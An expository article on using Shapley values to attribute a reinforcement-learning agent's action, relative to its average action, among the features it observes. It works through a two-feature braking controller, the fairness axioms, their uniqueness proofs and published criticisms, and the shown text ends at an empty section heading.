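# Shapley Value Explanations of an Agent's Action Relative to Its Average Action

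## An agent's action as a game among the features it observes

A Shapley value explanation takes the difference between an automated agent's action and its average action, and divides it among the pieces of information the agent had when it acted. If a driving system brakes harder than usual, the explanation attributes part of the extra braking to the short distance to the car ahead and part to how fast that distance is shrinking, and the parts add up to the total extra braking. The rule for dividing the difference comes from cooperative game theory, the branch of mathematics that studies how a group should share what its members produce together. Lloyd Shapley, an American mathematician, published the rule in 1953.

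### The agent and its average action

An agent is a system that repeatedly observes a state and chooses an action. The state describes the agent's surroundings at one moment, and a feature is one number the agent observes in it. Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2025), in *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*, give the velocity of an autonomous vehicle as an example of a feature; if an agent's state is its location, the x and y coordinates are two features. Most agents in this literature are trained by reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trying actions and receiving a numerical reward for the consequences.

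Training produces a policy, a function that maps an observed state to an action or to probabilities over actions. The method needs only a collection of states and a way to run the policy on states and record its outputs. It doesn't require knowing how the policy works internally or what reward it was trained on. Beechey and colleagues stress that their construction holds for any policy, optimal or not. The policy could be a neural network or a controller written by hand.

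Suppose that the action is a single number, such as a torque or a braking force. Many policies for tasks of this kind add some randomness: they draw the action from a bell curve of fixed width whose centre depends on the state. In that case Beechey and colleagues explain the centre of the curve, which is the expected action. (For an agent that picks from a list of separate actions, the probability of one of them can take the number's place.)

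The average action is the mean of the policy's action over a stated set of states. The word "stated" matters, because another set of states gives another average and therefore something else to explain. Subtract the average action from the action in the state of interest and the result is the action gap, which may be positive or negative. An attribution is the share of that gap assigned to one feature, in the units of the action. Write $\pi(s)$ for the action in the explained state $s$, $\bar{\pi}$ for the average action and $\phi_i$ for the attribution of feature $i$. With $n$ features, the attributions satisfy

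$$\pi(s) - \bar{\pi} = \phi_1 + \phi_2 + \dots + \phi_n .$$

Many rules would satisfy this identity, because it fixes only the total of the features' shares. For example, a rule could divide the gap equally among the features or assign all of it to the first feature on the list. The Shapley value determines how the gap is divided.

### A braking controller with two features

An invented controller, small enough to work through by hand, shows where the difficulty lies. It observes two features. Feature $a$ equals 1 if the car ahead is close and 0 if it is not; feature $b$ equals 1 if the gap to that car is closing fast and 0 if it is not. The controller brakes at

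$$2a + b + 3ab \quad \text{m/s}^2 .$$

The four combinations of $a$ and $b$ occur equally often.

| Car ahead close ($a$) | Closing fast ($b$) | Braking (m/s²) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 2 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 6 |

The average action is (0 + 2 + 1 + 6) / 4 = 2.25 m/s². When the car is close and the gap is closing fast, $a = b = 1$ and the controller brakes at 6 m/s², so the action gap is 6 − 2.25 = 3.75 m/s². The problem is to divide this 3.75 m/s² between the closeness of the car and the closing speed.

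Reading the answer off the formula does not get far. The 2 goes with $a$ and the 1 goes with $b$, but the 3 appears only when both features equal 1, and nothing in the formula assigns it to either of them. (With a neural network there would be no such formula to read in the first place.)

Another approach is to switch the features off one at a time, but this counts the product term twice, because setting either feature to 0 removes it. Setting $a$ to 0 reduces the braking from 6 to 1, a loss of 5. Setting $b$ to 0 instead reduces it from 6 to 2, a loss of 4. The two losses add up to 9, which is more than both the total braking of 6 and the gap of 3.75.

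One could also start with neither feature known and reveal just one. An observer who knows neither feature expects 2.25. Learning only that $a = 1$ raises that expectation to 4, the mean of 2 and 6, which is a rise of 1.75. Learning only that $b = 1$ raises it to 3.5, the mean of 1 and 6, which is a rise of 1.25. The two rises add up to 3, which is 0.75 less than the gap. Both calculations fail because what a feature adds depends on which other features are already known. Game theorists had encountered the same problem in economics, with people in place of features.

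### Players, coalitions and payoffs

Game theory has a non-cooperative branch, which studies the moves each player makes for himself, and a cooperative branch, which studies what groups can achieve and how they might share it. Serrano (2007), in *Cooperative Games*, counts the Shapley value among the cooperative branch's most central solution concepts, which are rules for choosing a division.

A cooperative game consists of a set of players and a characteristic function. Any subset of the players is a coalition, including the empty set and the full set. The characteristic function assigns each coalition one number, its payoff. Shapley (1967), in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, interpreted the payoff as the amount a coalition can be sure of winning whatever the other players do.

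Beechey and colleagues illustrate the idea with a parliament of 100 members, in which parties A and B hold 49 seats each and party C holds 2. A coalition of parties receives a payoff of 1 if it can pass a motion, which needs a simple majority, and 0 if it cannot. No party can pass a motion alone, but any two can. If the parties join a coalition one at a time, the second to join turns a losing coalition into a winning one, and the third adds nothing. Each party comes second in two of the six possible orders, so each party's Shapley value is 1/3, and C has as much voting power as A or B.

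In his economic setting, Shapley required that anyone who threatens a coalition lose almost nothing by doing so, and that the players have something like money, which they value on a common scale and can transfer to one another. Neither condition is a problem here, because distances and speeds cannot make threats and every payoff is already an amount of braking, measured in metres per second squared.

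### From players to features

To turn an action into a game, let the features of the explained state be the players. A coalition is then a subset of features whose values count as known, while the values of the remaining features stay hidden. The payoff of a coalition is the action that one would expect on the strength of the known values alone. Beechey and colleagues call this the continuous policy game, and for a coalition $C$ they define the payoff as

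$$v_s(C) = \mathbb{E}\left[\,\pi(S) \mid S_C = s_C\,\right].$$

This calculation averages the policy's action over the states that agree with the explained state $s$ on every feature in $C$, weighting each state by how often it occurs. This is one of several ways to fill in the hidden features. Beechey and colleagues note that filling them in without regard to the known features gives the same results when features are independent, as $a$ and $b$ are in the braking example.

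| Known features | States that agree with them | Payoff (m/s²) |
|---|---|---|
| none | all four | (0 + 2 + 1 + 6) / 4 = 2.25 |
| $a = 1$ | car close, closing fast or not | (2 + 6) / 2 = 4 |
| $b = 1$ | closing fast, car close or not | (1 + 6) / 2 = 3.5 |
| $a = 1$ and $b = 1$ | the explained state only | 6 |

The controller sees both features whenever it runs. A feature is "known" or "hidden" only in a calculation about the policy that the analyst performs afterwards. A policy takes a complete state as its input, so its output for a partial state is undefined until the analyst defines it with the characteristic function.

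The top and bottom rows of the table give the two payoffs in the identity. The payoff is the action itself when every feature is known and the average action when none is. In a textbook game, an empty coalition has a payoff of zero by convention. Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2023), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*, point out that this game differs because a model with no information about its input still has an expected output. Subtracting 2.25 from all four payoffs would restore the convention without changing the attributions, which depend only on differences between payoffs.

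### The Shapley formula

A feature's marginal contribution to a coalition is the change in payoff when that feature becomes known alongside the coalition's members. Feature $a$ contributes 4 − 2.25 = 1.75 when it joins the empty coalition and 6 − 3.5 = 2.5 when it joins $b$. A feature's Shapley value is its marginal contribution averaged over all orders in which the features can become known.

This ordering form of the formula is how Shapley himself explained the value in 1967. He placed the players in a random order, with all orders equally likely, and took the expected amount that each player adds to those who stand ahead of him. Let $N$ be the set of all $n$ features, let $O$ be one order of them, and let $P_i(O)$ be the set of features that come before $i$ in that order. Then

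$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{n!} \sum_{O} \Big[ v_s\big(P_i(O) \cup \{i\}\big) - v_s\big(P_i(O)\big) \Big],$$

where the sum runs over all $n!$ orders.

The ordering form shows why the attributions add up to the action gap. When the features are revealed one by one, in any order, the payoff starts at the average action and ends at the action in the explained state. Each marginal contribution is the change in payoff from revealing one feature, so the contributions sum to the gap. The attributions average these contributions over all orders, so they sum to the gap too.

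Many orders repeat the same comparison. If five features come before $i$, the payoff with those five known does not depend on how they lined up among themselves. Grouping the orders by the set of features ahead of $i$ gives the subset form, which is the one most papers print:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{C \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|C|!\,(n - |C| - 1)!}{n!} \Big[ v_s(C \cup \{i\}) - v_s(C) \Big].$$

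Here $|C|$ is the number of features in $C$, and the sum runs over every coalition that leaves $i$ out. The fraction is the proportion of the $n!$ possible feature orders in which exactly the members of $C$ come before $i$, because there are $|C|!$ ways to arrange the features ahead of $i$ and $(n - |C| - 1)!$ ways to arrange those behind it. The weights for one feature add up to 1, so its Shapley value is a weighted average of its marginal contributions.

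In a random order of the features, a given feature is equally likely to take any position. Each possible size of the coalition ahead of it, from zero to $n - 1$, therefore receives a total weight of $1/n$, split equally among the coalitions of that size. With three features, the empty coalition has weight 1/3, each of the two single-feature coalitions has 1/6, and the pair has 1/3. With ten features, the empty coalition has weight 1/10, whereas each of the 126 coalitions of four other features has 1/1,260. A feature's contribution when it is the only one known, or the last one missing, counts for much more than its contribution to any particular mid-sized coalition.

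Shapley used this fact to solve one of his economic models with almost no calculation. A landlord owns a cornfield, and the other $n - 1$ players are landless peasants, whose labour yields a crop that depends on how many of them work. Nothing grows until the landlord joins. If he joins in position $k$, $k - 1$ peasants are already there, and his marginal contribution is the whole crop they can raise. All positions are equally likely, so his value is the average of those crops over $k = 1$ to $n$. If every worker adds the same amount to the crop, the landlord gets half of the total and the peasants divide the other half equally.

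The Shapley value averages a feature's contribution over every order in which the features can be added, even though a feature might have a more natural place in the sequence. The justification is that Shapley proved in 1953 that no other rule meets a short list of conditions on a fair division.

### The braking example worked out

With two features there are only two orders, and each has weight 1/2.

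| Order in which features become known | Added by $a$ | Added by $b$ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| $a$, then $b$ | 4 − 2.25 = 1.75 | 6 − 4 = 2 | 3.75 |
| $b$, then $a$ | 6 − 3.5 = 2.5 | 3.5 − 2.25 = 1.25 | 3.75 |
| Average | 2.125 | 1.625 | 3.75 |

The closeness of the car accounts for 2.125 m/s² of the extra braking and the closing speed for 1.625 m/s². The average action and these two contributions sum to the agent's action: 2.25 + 2.125 + 1.625 = 6 m/s².

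Each feature adds more when it becomes known second, because the product term $3ab$ then has its full effect. If the controller braked at $2a + b$ instead, $a$ would contribute 1 and $b$ would contribute 0.5 in either order, and no averaging would be necessary. The Shapley value also corrects the two attempts to measure one feature at a time. Revealing each feature first gave contributions of 1.75 and 1.25, which sum to 0.75 less than the gap. Revealing each feature last gives 2.5 and 2, which sum to 0.75 more than the gap. With two features, the Shapley value is the midpoint of each feature's first and last contributions, so the shortfall and the excess cancel.

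Each of the four states has its own game with its own payoffs, but the average action is 2.25 in all of them.

| $a$ | $b$ | Braking | Action gap | Attribution of $a$ | Attribution of $b$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | −2.25 | −1.375 | −0.875 |
| 1 | 0 | 2 | −0.25 | +1.375 | −1.625 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | −1.25 | −2.125 | +0.875 |
| 1 | 1 | 6 | +3.75 | +2.125 | +1.625 |

In the second row, the car ahead is close but the gap is not closing fast. The controller brakes at 2 m/s², only 0.25 m/s² below its average. The difference is small because two much larger attributions nearly cancel. The closeness of the car raises the braking by 1.375 m/s², and the low closing speed lowers it by 1.625 m/s².

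Feature $b$ equals zero in that row, so the terms containing it drop out of the braking formula. Its attribution is still the larger of the two in size, because the expected braking allows for some chance that the gap is closing fast until $b$ is known, and learning that $b$ is zero removes that chance. When the car is already known to be close, this lowers the expected action from 4 to 2.

Economic theorists often assume superadditivity, which means that two separate coalitions earn at least as much after merging as they earned apart. Beechey and colleagues drop this assumption in their 2025 paper. The derivation of the Shapley value does not need it, and it does not fit their game, in which the payoff can fall when a player joins because a piece of information can lower an expected action as easily as raise it.

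The table also shows that an attribution applies to a feature's value in one particular state. "The car ahead is close" has an attribution of 2.125 when the gap is closing fast and 1.375 when it is not. Averaging a feature's attributions over all the states doesn't give a general score for the feature, because each attribution column adds up to zero. Beechey and colleagues prove a matching result for action probabilities. They show that every feature's attributions average to zero over the steady-state distribution, which records how often the agent visits each state while it follows its policy. The attributions cancel because they measure departures from an average taken over those same states.

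### How the method reached agents

Shapley first circulated the value in a 1951 RAND Corporation memorandum and published it in 1953 as "A Value for n-Person Games". For decades the players were people, firms or parties. Lipovetsky and Conklin brought the idea into statistics in a 2001 paper on regression, treating the explanatory variables as the players and the variation that the regression accounts for as the payoff. Their result described a model's fit to a whole dataset, not any single prediction.

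Štrumbelj and Kononenko turned to explaining single predictions. The first version of their approach, published with a third author in 2009, obtained each coalition's payoff by training a new model on only the features in that coalition. This soon becomes unworkable as the number of features grows, because every subset needs its own model. In papers from 2010 and 2014, they instead kept the original model and filled in the hidden features with values sampled from the data. This change is important for agents because the payoffs then come from the model that actually makes the decisions, rather than from different models trained on fewer features.

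In 2017 Lundberg and Lee published SHAP, a framework for Shapley attributions of model outputs, along with a Python package that computes approximate attributions for any model. The framework extends easily to agents because a policy is also a function from numbers to numbers. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) treats the state as the input, the action as the output and the policy as the model.

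Rizzo, Vantini and Chawla treated an agent's action as a game among its features in 2019, for an agent that controls traffic signals. Within about three years, other groups had done the same for drones, automatic docking and a robot that moves a lever. They were engineers who had a controller to explain and a software package they could apply to it. In 2023, Beechey and colleagues objected that this work had adopted the software's assumption that features are independent, and had not examined what the resulting numbers mean for an agent. The second objection seems more serious to me.

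An analyst can replace the independence assumption with another, but even a carefully computed number is of little use if its meaning isn't settled.

In their own framework, Shapley Values for Explaining Reinforcement Learning (SVERL), they define the characteristic function first and then ask what its Shapley values measure. The 2023 paper defines one game for the action that a policy outputs and another for the probability of an action, but it is mostly about how features contribute to the agent's performance. The 2025 extension sorts the possible targets into behaviour, outcomes and predictions, and an action measured against its average falls under behaviour. It also defines the continuous policy game and proves that the Shapley values are the only attributions that meet the conditions on fair division. That part of the framework is theoretical so far. The paper works through no example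 with continuous actions, because that would require estimating how often the agent visits each region of a continuous state space.

The other obstacle is the amount of computation. Two features require four payoffs, ten require 1,024, and thirty require more than a billion, and each payoff is an average over states. Beechey and Şimşek (2025) address this in *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning* with FastSVERL, which trains one model to estimate the payoffs and a second to estimate the attributions, so the full calculation doesn't have to be repeated for each new state.

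## What the axioms require of an attribution

The Shapley value is the only way to divide a game's payoff that satisfies four conditions, called axioms. For an agent, the payoffs are expected actions, so each axiom constrains how an explanation may divide the action gap. Below, $\phi_i(v)$ is the attribution of feature $i$ in the game with characteristic function $v$.

### Four conditions on dividing an action

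Efficiency requires the attributions to add up to the difference between the payoff when every feature is known and the payoff when none is:

$$\sum_{i \in N} \phi_i(v) = v(N) - v(\varnothing).$$

For an agent, the right-hand side is the action gap. In the braking example, the shares of closeness and closing speed must total 3.75 m/s², with no separate entry for their interaction and no unexplained remainder. *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) treats efficiency as part of the problem's framing, since the aim is to apportion the entire difference.

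Symmetry requires equal attributions for two features that add the same amount to every coalition:

$$\phi_i(v) = \phi_j(v) \quad \text{if} \quad v(C \cup \{i\}) = v(C \cup \{j\}) \ \text{ for every } C \subseteq N \setminus \{i,j\}.$$

A sensor's position in the list of inputs therefore cannot affect its share. The condition compares payoffs, which depend on both the policy's formula and how often each feature value occurs. Suppose a different controller brakes at $a + b$. The car ahead is close in half of the states, and the gap closes fast in a tenth of them, independently of closeness. When both features equal 1, $a$ gets 0.5 and $b$ gets 0.9, because learning the rarer fact changes the expected action more. Sundararajan and Najmi count such a case as a failure of symmetry, since they apply the axiom to the function the model computes. Shapley's own condition still holds, because the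 two features have different payoffs.

Nullity requires a zero for any feature that never changes the payoff:

$$\phi_i(v) = 0 \quad \text{if} \quad v(C \cup \{i\}) = v(C) \ \text{ for every } C \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}.$$

Suppose the braking controller also receives the outside temperature but ignores it, and temperature is unrelated to traffic. Learning the temperature then never changes the expected braking, so its attribution must be zero. If gaps between cars were shorter in cold weather, the temperature would carry information about $a$. The conditional game fills in hidden features from states that agree with the known ones, so it could then give temperature a nonzero attribution even though the controller still ignores it.

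Linearity concerns combinations of games. For any two games $u$ and $v$ with the same features, and any numbers $\alpha$ and $\beta$,

$$\phi_i(\alpha u + \beta v) = \alpha\,\phi_i(u) + \beta\,\phi_i(v).$$

Many authors use the special case in which both numbers equal 1 and call it additivity. If an agent averages the outputs of two networks, linearity makes each feature's attribution the average of its attributions for the two networks. Linearity also lets an analyst explain an action in pieces. For example, the braking controller is the sum of $2a + b$ and $3ab$. In the explained state, the additive piece has a gap of 1.5, of which $a$ gets 1 and $b$ gets 0.5. The product piece averages 0.75 and reaches 3, so its gap is 2.25, and symmetry gives each feature 1.125. Adding the attributions for the two pieces gives 2.125 for $a$ and 1.625 for $b$, the same as before. The axiom covers only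 weighted sums, so if a safety system applies the larger of two braking commands, linearity doesn't connect the explanation of the result to the explanations of the two commands.

### What each axiom rules out

Hiding one feature while the other stays known gives shares that total 4.5, and revealing one while the other stays hidden gives shares that total 3. Neither total equals the gap of 3.75. Both rules satisfy symmetry, nullity and linearity, so only efficiency excludes them.

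Other rules give attributions with the correct total but violate a different axiom. The table shows the results of applying them to the braking controller, with the ignored temperature reading added as a third feature.

| Rule | Closeness ($a$) | Closing speed ($b$) | Temperature | Total | Axiom it breaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hide one feature at a time | 2.5 | 2 | 0 | 4.5 | Efficiency |
| Reveal one feature at a time | 1.75 | 1.25 | 0 | 3 | Efficiency |
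| Split the gap among all features | 1.25 | 1.25 | 1.25 | 3.75 | Nullity |
| Always reveal $a$, then $b$, then temperature | 1.75 | 2 | 0 | 3.75 | Symmetry |
| Split the gap among features that are not null | 1.875 | 1.875 | 0 | 3.75 | Linearity |
| Shapley value | 2.125 | 1.625 | 0 | 3.75 | None |

The rule that breaks linearity comes from *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020), which uses it to show how much depends on that axiom. For a controller that brakes at $2a + b$, the rule gives 1 to $a$ and 0.5 to $b$ when applied to the two terms separately. Linearity requires the same values when the rule is applied to their sum, but it gives 0.75 to each.

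The table also shows that nullity does not follow from the other three axioms, although Beechey and colleagues write that it is a direct consequence of them. Splitting the gap equally among all features is efficient, symmetric and linear, but it gives 1.25 m/s² to a temperature reading that changes nothing, so the uniqueness theorem needs all four axioms.

### The uniqueness proof

The proof breaks a complicated game into games so simple that the axioms allow only one way to divide each game's payoff. *Unifying Attribution-Based Explanations Using Functional Decomposition* (2024) gives a version based on a 1975 paper by the game theorist Pradeep Dubey.

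The simple games are unanimity games. For a non-empty set of features $T$, the unanimity game $u_T$ assigns 1 to every coalition that contains all of $T$ and 0 to every other coalition. Multiplied by a number $c$, the game has value $c$ when all of $T$ is known and 0 otherwise. Features outside $T$ never change the value, so by nullity they get zero. The members of $T$ are interchangeable, so by symmetry they get equal shares. By efficiency those shares sum to $c$, so each member gets $c/|T|$.

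Under the axioms, the proof can also ignore the average action. A game that assigns 2.25 to every coalition has only null features, so by linearity, subtracting it from the braking game changes no attribution.

Any game with an empty payoff of zero is a weighted sum of unanimity games, and only one set of weights works. To find the weights, start with single features and work upwards. The weight of $T$ is whatever part of its payoff the smaller sets inside it have not already supplied:

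$$c_T = v(T) - v(\varnothing) - \sum_{\varnothing \ne R \subsetneq T} c_R .$$

| Set $T$ | Weight $c_T$ (m/s²) | Share of $a$ | Share of $b$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $a$ alone | 4 − 2.25 = 1.75 | 1.75 | 0 |
| $b$ alone | 3.5 − 2.25 = 1.25 | 0 | 1.25 |
| $a$ and $b$ together | 6 − 2.25 − 1.75 − 1.25 = 0.75 | 0.375 | 0.375 |
| Total | 3.75 | 2.125 | 1.625 |

Linearity then says to add up each feature's shares, which gives

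$$\phi_i(v) = \sum_{T \ni i} \frac{c_T}{|T|}.$$

At most one rule can satisfy the axioms, because any such rule must produce these numbers. The Shapley value does satisfy them. Its attributions sum to the gap because the contributions along every order do. A null feature contributes zero in every order, so its attribution is zero. Swapping two interchangeable features turns each order into another with the same weight, so the two features receive equal attributions. Linearity holds because the formula only adds, subtracts and weights payoffs.

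The pair's weight is 0.75 even though the product term in the controller's formula is $3ab$. Rewriting the formula around the average value of each feature, which is one half, accounts for the difference:

$$2a + b + 3ab = 2.25 + 3.5\left(a - \tfrac12\right) + 2.5\left(b - \tfrac12\right) + 3\left(a - \tfrac12\right)\left(b - \tfrac12\right).$$

With $a = b = 1$, the last three terms equal 1.75, 1.25 and 0.75. Most of the product's effect belongs to the average action or to one feature alone, and only 0.75 m/s² depends on both features differing from their averages. The Shapley value splits this amount equally between them. Someone who rejects the equal split but accepts the rest of the proof can move at most 0.375 m/s² from one feature to the other, as long as neither is credited with more than the whole 0.75. In a policy with hundreds of features and strong interactions, the shared weights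 can make up much more of the gap.

### Young's theorem and SHAP's three properties

Efficiency and nullity are easy to defend as conditions on an explanation. Linearity is harder, because few people who ask why a car braked have a view about sums of games. In 1985 the economist H. Peyton Young found a characterisation that does without it. The theorem, as van Batenburg states it in *Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations* (2025), is that the Shapley value is the only efficient and symmetric rule that also satisfies strong monotonicity. That condition compares one feature across two games $v$ and $w$:

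$$\phi_i(v) \ge \phi_i(w) \quad \text{if} \quad v(C \cup \{i\}) - v(C) \ge w(C \cup \{i\}) - w(C) \ \text{ for every } C \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}.$$

If engineers retrain the braking controller and closeness now adds at least as much expected braking as before, whichever other features are known, then the attribution to closeness must not fall. If closeness adds exactly as much as before in every case, the condition applies in both directions, so its attribution must stay the same even if the other features' contributions change. *Interpretable feature subset selection* (2020) states Young's axiom in this equal-contributions form, which economists call marginality.

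The braking game shows how the theorem works without linearity. In a game that contains only the pair's weight of 0.75, the features are interchangeable, so each gets 0.375. Adding the 1.75 that depends on $a$ alone doesn't change $b$'s contributions, so $b$ keeps 0.375 and, by efficiency, $a$ gets the remaining 2.125 of the new total of 2.5. Then adding the 1.25 that depends on $b$ alone doesn't change $a$'s contributions, so $a$ keeps 2.125 and $b$ gets the remaining 1.625. Young's general proof applies the same reasoning by induction on the number of unanimity games.

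Lundberg and Lee (2017) use this theorem to justify SHAP in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*. They require three properties of an explanation. Local accuracy means that the attributions and a base value sum to the model's output. This is efficiency when the base value is the average action. Consistency is strong monotonicity applied to two models. If a feature contributes at least as much in one model as in the other, regardless of the other inputs, its attribution must be at least as large in that model. Missingness assigns zero attribution to any feature that is absent from the input. It differs from nullity, which concerns a feature that is present but makes no difference. When an agent has observed all its features, missingness imposes no restriction.

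The Shapley value is not the only attribution with these three properties. Lundberg and Lee claimed that it was, and that Young's symmetry condition was redundant in their setting, but Sundararajan and Najmi gave a counterexample. Their function is the product of three features, each of which is almost always 0 but equals 1 in the explained input. A rule that reveals the features in one fixed order also has all three properties, but it assigns almost all of the output to the last feature, while the Shapley value assigns a third to each. In the braking example, the fixed-order rule that reveals $a$ first gives attributions of 1.75 and 2.

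Van Batenburg proved in 2025 that fixed-order rules satisfy the three properties. He traced the mistake in the original argument to a step that exchanges two features and so assumes the symmetry it was meant to establish. He then proved a corrected theorem that restores symmetry as a condition on the features present in the input. He also found a fault in the formula as Lundberg and Lee printed it. In an example with three features, one missing, the formula gives attributions that total 1 when the output is 2. The ordinary Shapley formula does not have this fault. *A Video Is Not Worth a Thousand Words* (2025) still repeats the three-property version without symmetry.

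The repair matters because symmetry is one of the conditions critics dispute. Without symmetry, an analyst could reveal the features in any order, and each order could give a different explanation that still satisfies local accuracy and consistency.

### What the theorem takes as given

The axioms determine how to divide the payoffs once someone has chosen what those payoffs are. Sundararajan and Najmi argue that this undermines the usual appeal to uniqueness, because researchers had proposed several characteristic functions for the same model, each with its own unique Shapley value, and the results differed widely.

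One of their examples has two features, $x$ and $y$, and a model that outputs $y^2$ and never uses $x$. Nearly all the data have $x = 1$, with $y$ equal to 1 or 2 equally often. The case to explain is a very rare one in which both features equal 5. The output is 25 and the average is about 2.5. Learning either $x = 5$ or $y = 5$ identifies the rare case, so each feature gets 11.25 in the conditional game. Nullity holds for the payoffs, because learning $x$ changes the expected output, but it fails for the model, because $x$ gets credit without being used. Someone auditing a policy for a forbidden input would want nullity to hold for the model.

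Their example of a failure of linearity is less convincing. They add a second model that outputs $x$, and report that $y$ gets 22.5 from the first model, nothing from the second and 13.25 from the sum. But they include only one feature in the game for each separate model and two in the game for the sum. If both features are included in every game, $y$ gets 11.25 from the first model and 2 from the second, which add up to 13.25. An expectation is linear in the function it averages, so the conditional game preserves linearity as long as the features and the data stay the same.

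The axioms do not determine which features to list. Kumar and colleagues show this with a redundant feature. Suppose the braking controller gets its closing-speed reading twice, from two sensors that always agree. In the conditional game, either reading is as informative as both. The Shapley value then gives 2.25 to closeness and 0.75 to each sensor, so closing speed earns 1.5 in total instead of 1.625, even though the controller brakes exactly as it did before. Symmetry gives the two copies equal credit, but the axioms do not require their combined credit to equal that of the original feature.

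Sundararajan and Najmi respond by stating the axioms for the model instead of the payoffs. They replace each hidden feature with its value from one chosen reference input, a method they call Baseline Shapley, and prove a uniqueness theorem for it. With continuous features, infinitely many methods satisfy the usual four axioms, so the theorem needs two more. One requires that changing a feature's units or zero point not change its attribution. The other, demand monotonicity, requires that if the model's output never decreases as a feature increases, raising that feature should not reduce its attribution.

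Replacing demand monotonicity with a proportionality condition singles out a different method, Integrated Gradients, which adds up the model's slopes along a straight line from the reference input to the explained one. For the cube of $x_1 + x_2$, with inputs of 5 and 1 and a reference of zero, Baseline Shapley divides the output of 216 into 170 and 46, while Integrated Gradients divides it into 180 and 36. Each method is the only one that satisfies its own list of axioms. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a survey of both traditions, notes that many axioms for such path methods have direct counterparts in game theory, so the two lists differ less than their vocabularies suggest.

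### Whether the axioms suit explanation

Kumar and colleagues accept the theorem but doubt that its axioms describe what people want from an explanation. They direct much of their criticism at additivity, which a game theory textbook by Osborne and Rubinstein calls "mathematically convenient" and less innocuous than the other axioms. Adding two games has no obvious meaning when the games represent firms or parliaments. Addition makes more sense for agents, whose actions are often weighted sums of several controllers' outputs. Sundararajan and Najmi defend linearity on similar grounds, arguing that an attribution forces a model into the form of a sum, so it should at least preserve the sums already in the model. Kumar and colleagues concede that an attribution needs additivity to be informative about an additive model.

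They object to the results in other models. Take a model that multiplies independent features, each with an average of zero. Unless every feature is known, the expected output is zero, so the Shapley value divides the output equally among the features, whatever their values. If the features equal 10 and 0.1, the output is 1 and each gets 0.5. This doesn't help someone who wants to know which change to the input would change the output most.

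Dropping additivity would not remove the problem, though. Only the full coalition has a payoff in this game, so symmetry and efficiency already force the equal split. The split also has a rationale, since hiding either feature brings the expected output to zero. A policy's sensitivity to a small change in one reading is a separate quantity, which an analyst can measure directly.

Defenders of the Shapley value can also derive it without additivity. Young's theorem does this, and *SHAP-XRT* (2022) mentions another way, which replaces nullity, symmetry and linearity with a single condition called balanced contributions. This condition requires that, for any two features, removing either one from the game reduces the other's attribution by the same amount. Without closing speed as a player, closeness would get 1.75 instead of 2.125, and without closeness, closing speed would get 1.25 instead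 of 1.625. The loss is 0.375 in both cases. Anyone who rejects the Shapley value for lacking a natural justification has to reject both of these derivations as well.

The consistency axiom supports a practical argument for Shapley values. *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (2018) compares SHAP with the Saabas method, an earlier way to explain individual decision-tree predictions. The Saabas method satisfies local accuracy and missingness but not consistency, so a feature's attribution can fall even when the model is changed to rely on it more. That would be a serious defect when comparing two versions of a policy. However, this is an argument against only one rival method, and it does not show that people should want to divide credit among features in this way at all.

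Averaging over all orders may also produce explanations unlike those people give. Kumar and colleagues cite research by the computer scientist Tim Miller, who found that people select a few telling contrasts when they explain an event. In one example, a beetle grows long wings if it lives at a certain temperature and carries at least one of two mutations. If the beetle has both mutations, people prefer to cite the temperature, since neither mutation was necessary by itself. If long wings count as a payoff of 1 and short wings as 0, the Shapley value is 2/3 for the temperature and 1/6 for each mutation. The temperature gets the most credit, as it does when people explain the wings, but both mutations also get some, and a person might leave them out.

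Verdinelli and Wasserman, in *Feature Importance* (2023), ask why a variable's importance should depend on every subset of the others, and why anyone would expect importance to be additive when variables interact. They also ask what a Shapley value of 7.2 means. Attributions of an action at least have units. In the braking example, 2.125 m/s² is the average change in expected braking when closeness becomes known, but no single comparison yields that figure, because closeness adds either 1.75 or 2.5 m/s². *A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures* (2025) makes the same complaint, that the numbers do not correspond to anything tangible such as a percentage of explained variance. Both works deal mainly with how well variables predict an outcome across a population, so their objections to the averaging apply to single actions more directly than their objections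 about prediction do.

The criticism is strongest when people use the values to choose features. Fryer, Strümke and Nguyen (2021), in *Shapley values for feature selection*, construct toy examples in which the axioms may work against that goal. This could happen with the two closing-speed sensors, which each get 0.75 and so look less important than closeness. An engineer could remove either one without losing information, but removing both because of their low scores would lose the closing speed entirely. A fair division of credit does not show which of these situations applies. *Is Data Shapley Not Better than Random in Data Selection?* (2026) similarly argues that satisfying the fairness axioms does not guarantee that a score is good at selecting training examples, although fairness is still desirable because it keeps a poor example from getting an inflated score.

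Huang and Marques-Silva take the argument further in *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023), which compares attributions with formal explanations. A formal explanation is a set of features that suffices for the model's output and contains nothing redundant. They found that an irrelevant feature, meaning one that appears in no such set, can have a larger Shapley value than a relevant one. The braking controller's product term, $3ab$, shows a mild version of the conflict when taken alone. When $a = 0$ and $b = 1$, the term is zero because the car is not close, and the closing speed is irrelevant. The attributions are −1.125 for $a$ and +0.375 for $b$. Closing speed gets a share because learning it would raise the expected output for an observer who did not yet know the distance.

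One defence is that the two approaches measure different things. *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023) reports this reply and rejects it because it finds no meaning for the numbers that would not mislead a decision-maker. *Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023) points to the early claims of Štrumbelj and Kononenko, who said that a feature with no influence on a prediction gets zero and that the axioms together ensure that the contributions reflect every effect. These claims invite the reading that the critics refute, but the axiom guarantees zero only for a feature that adds nothing to any coalition. The defence therefore works for an explanation presented as a division of the action gap, but not for one presented as a list of the features that made the action inevitable.

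Methods that select features have no comparable theorem. Covert, Lundberg and Lee found in *Explaining by Removing* (2020) that such methods have analogues of symmetry, nullity and marginality, but apparently none of efficiency or additivity, and that the properties they have are not enough to single out one method. An analyst who needs a short list of features therefore has to justify the choice of method on other grounds.

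### Values that drop an axiom

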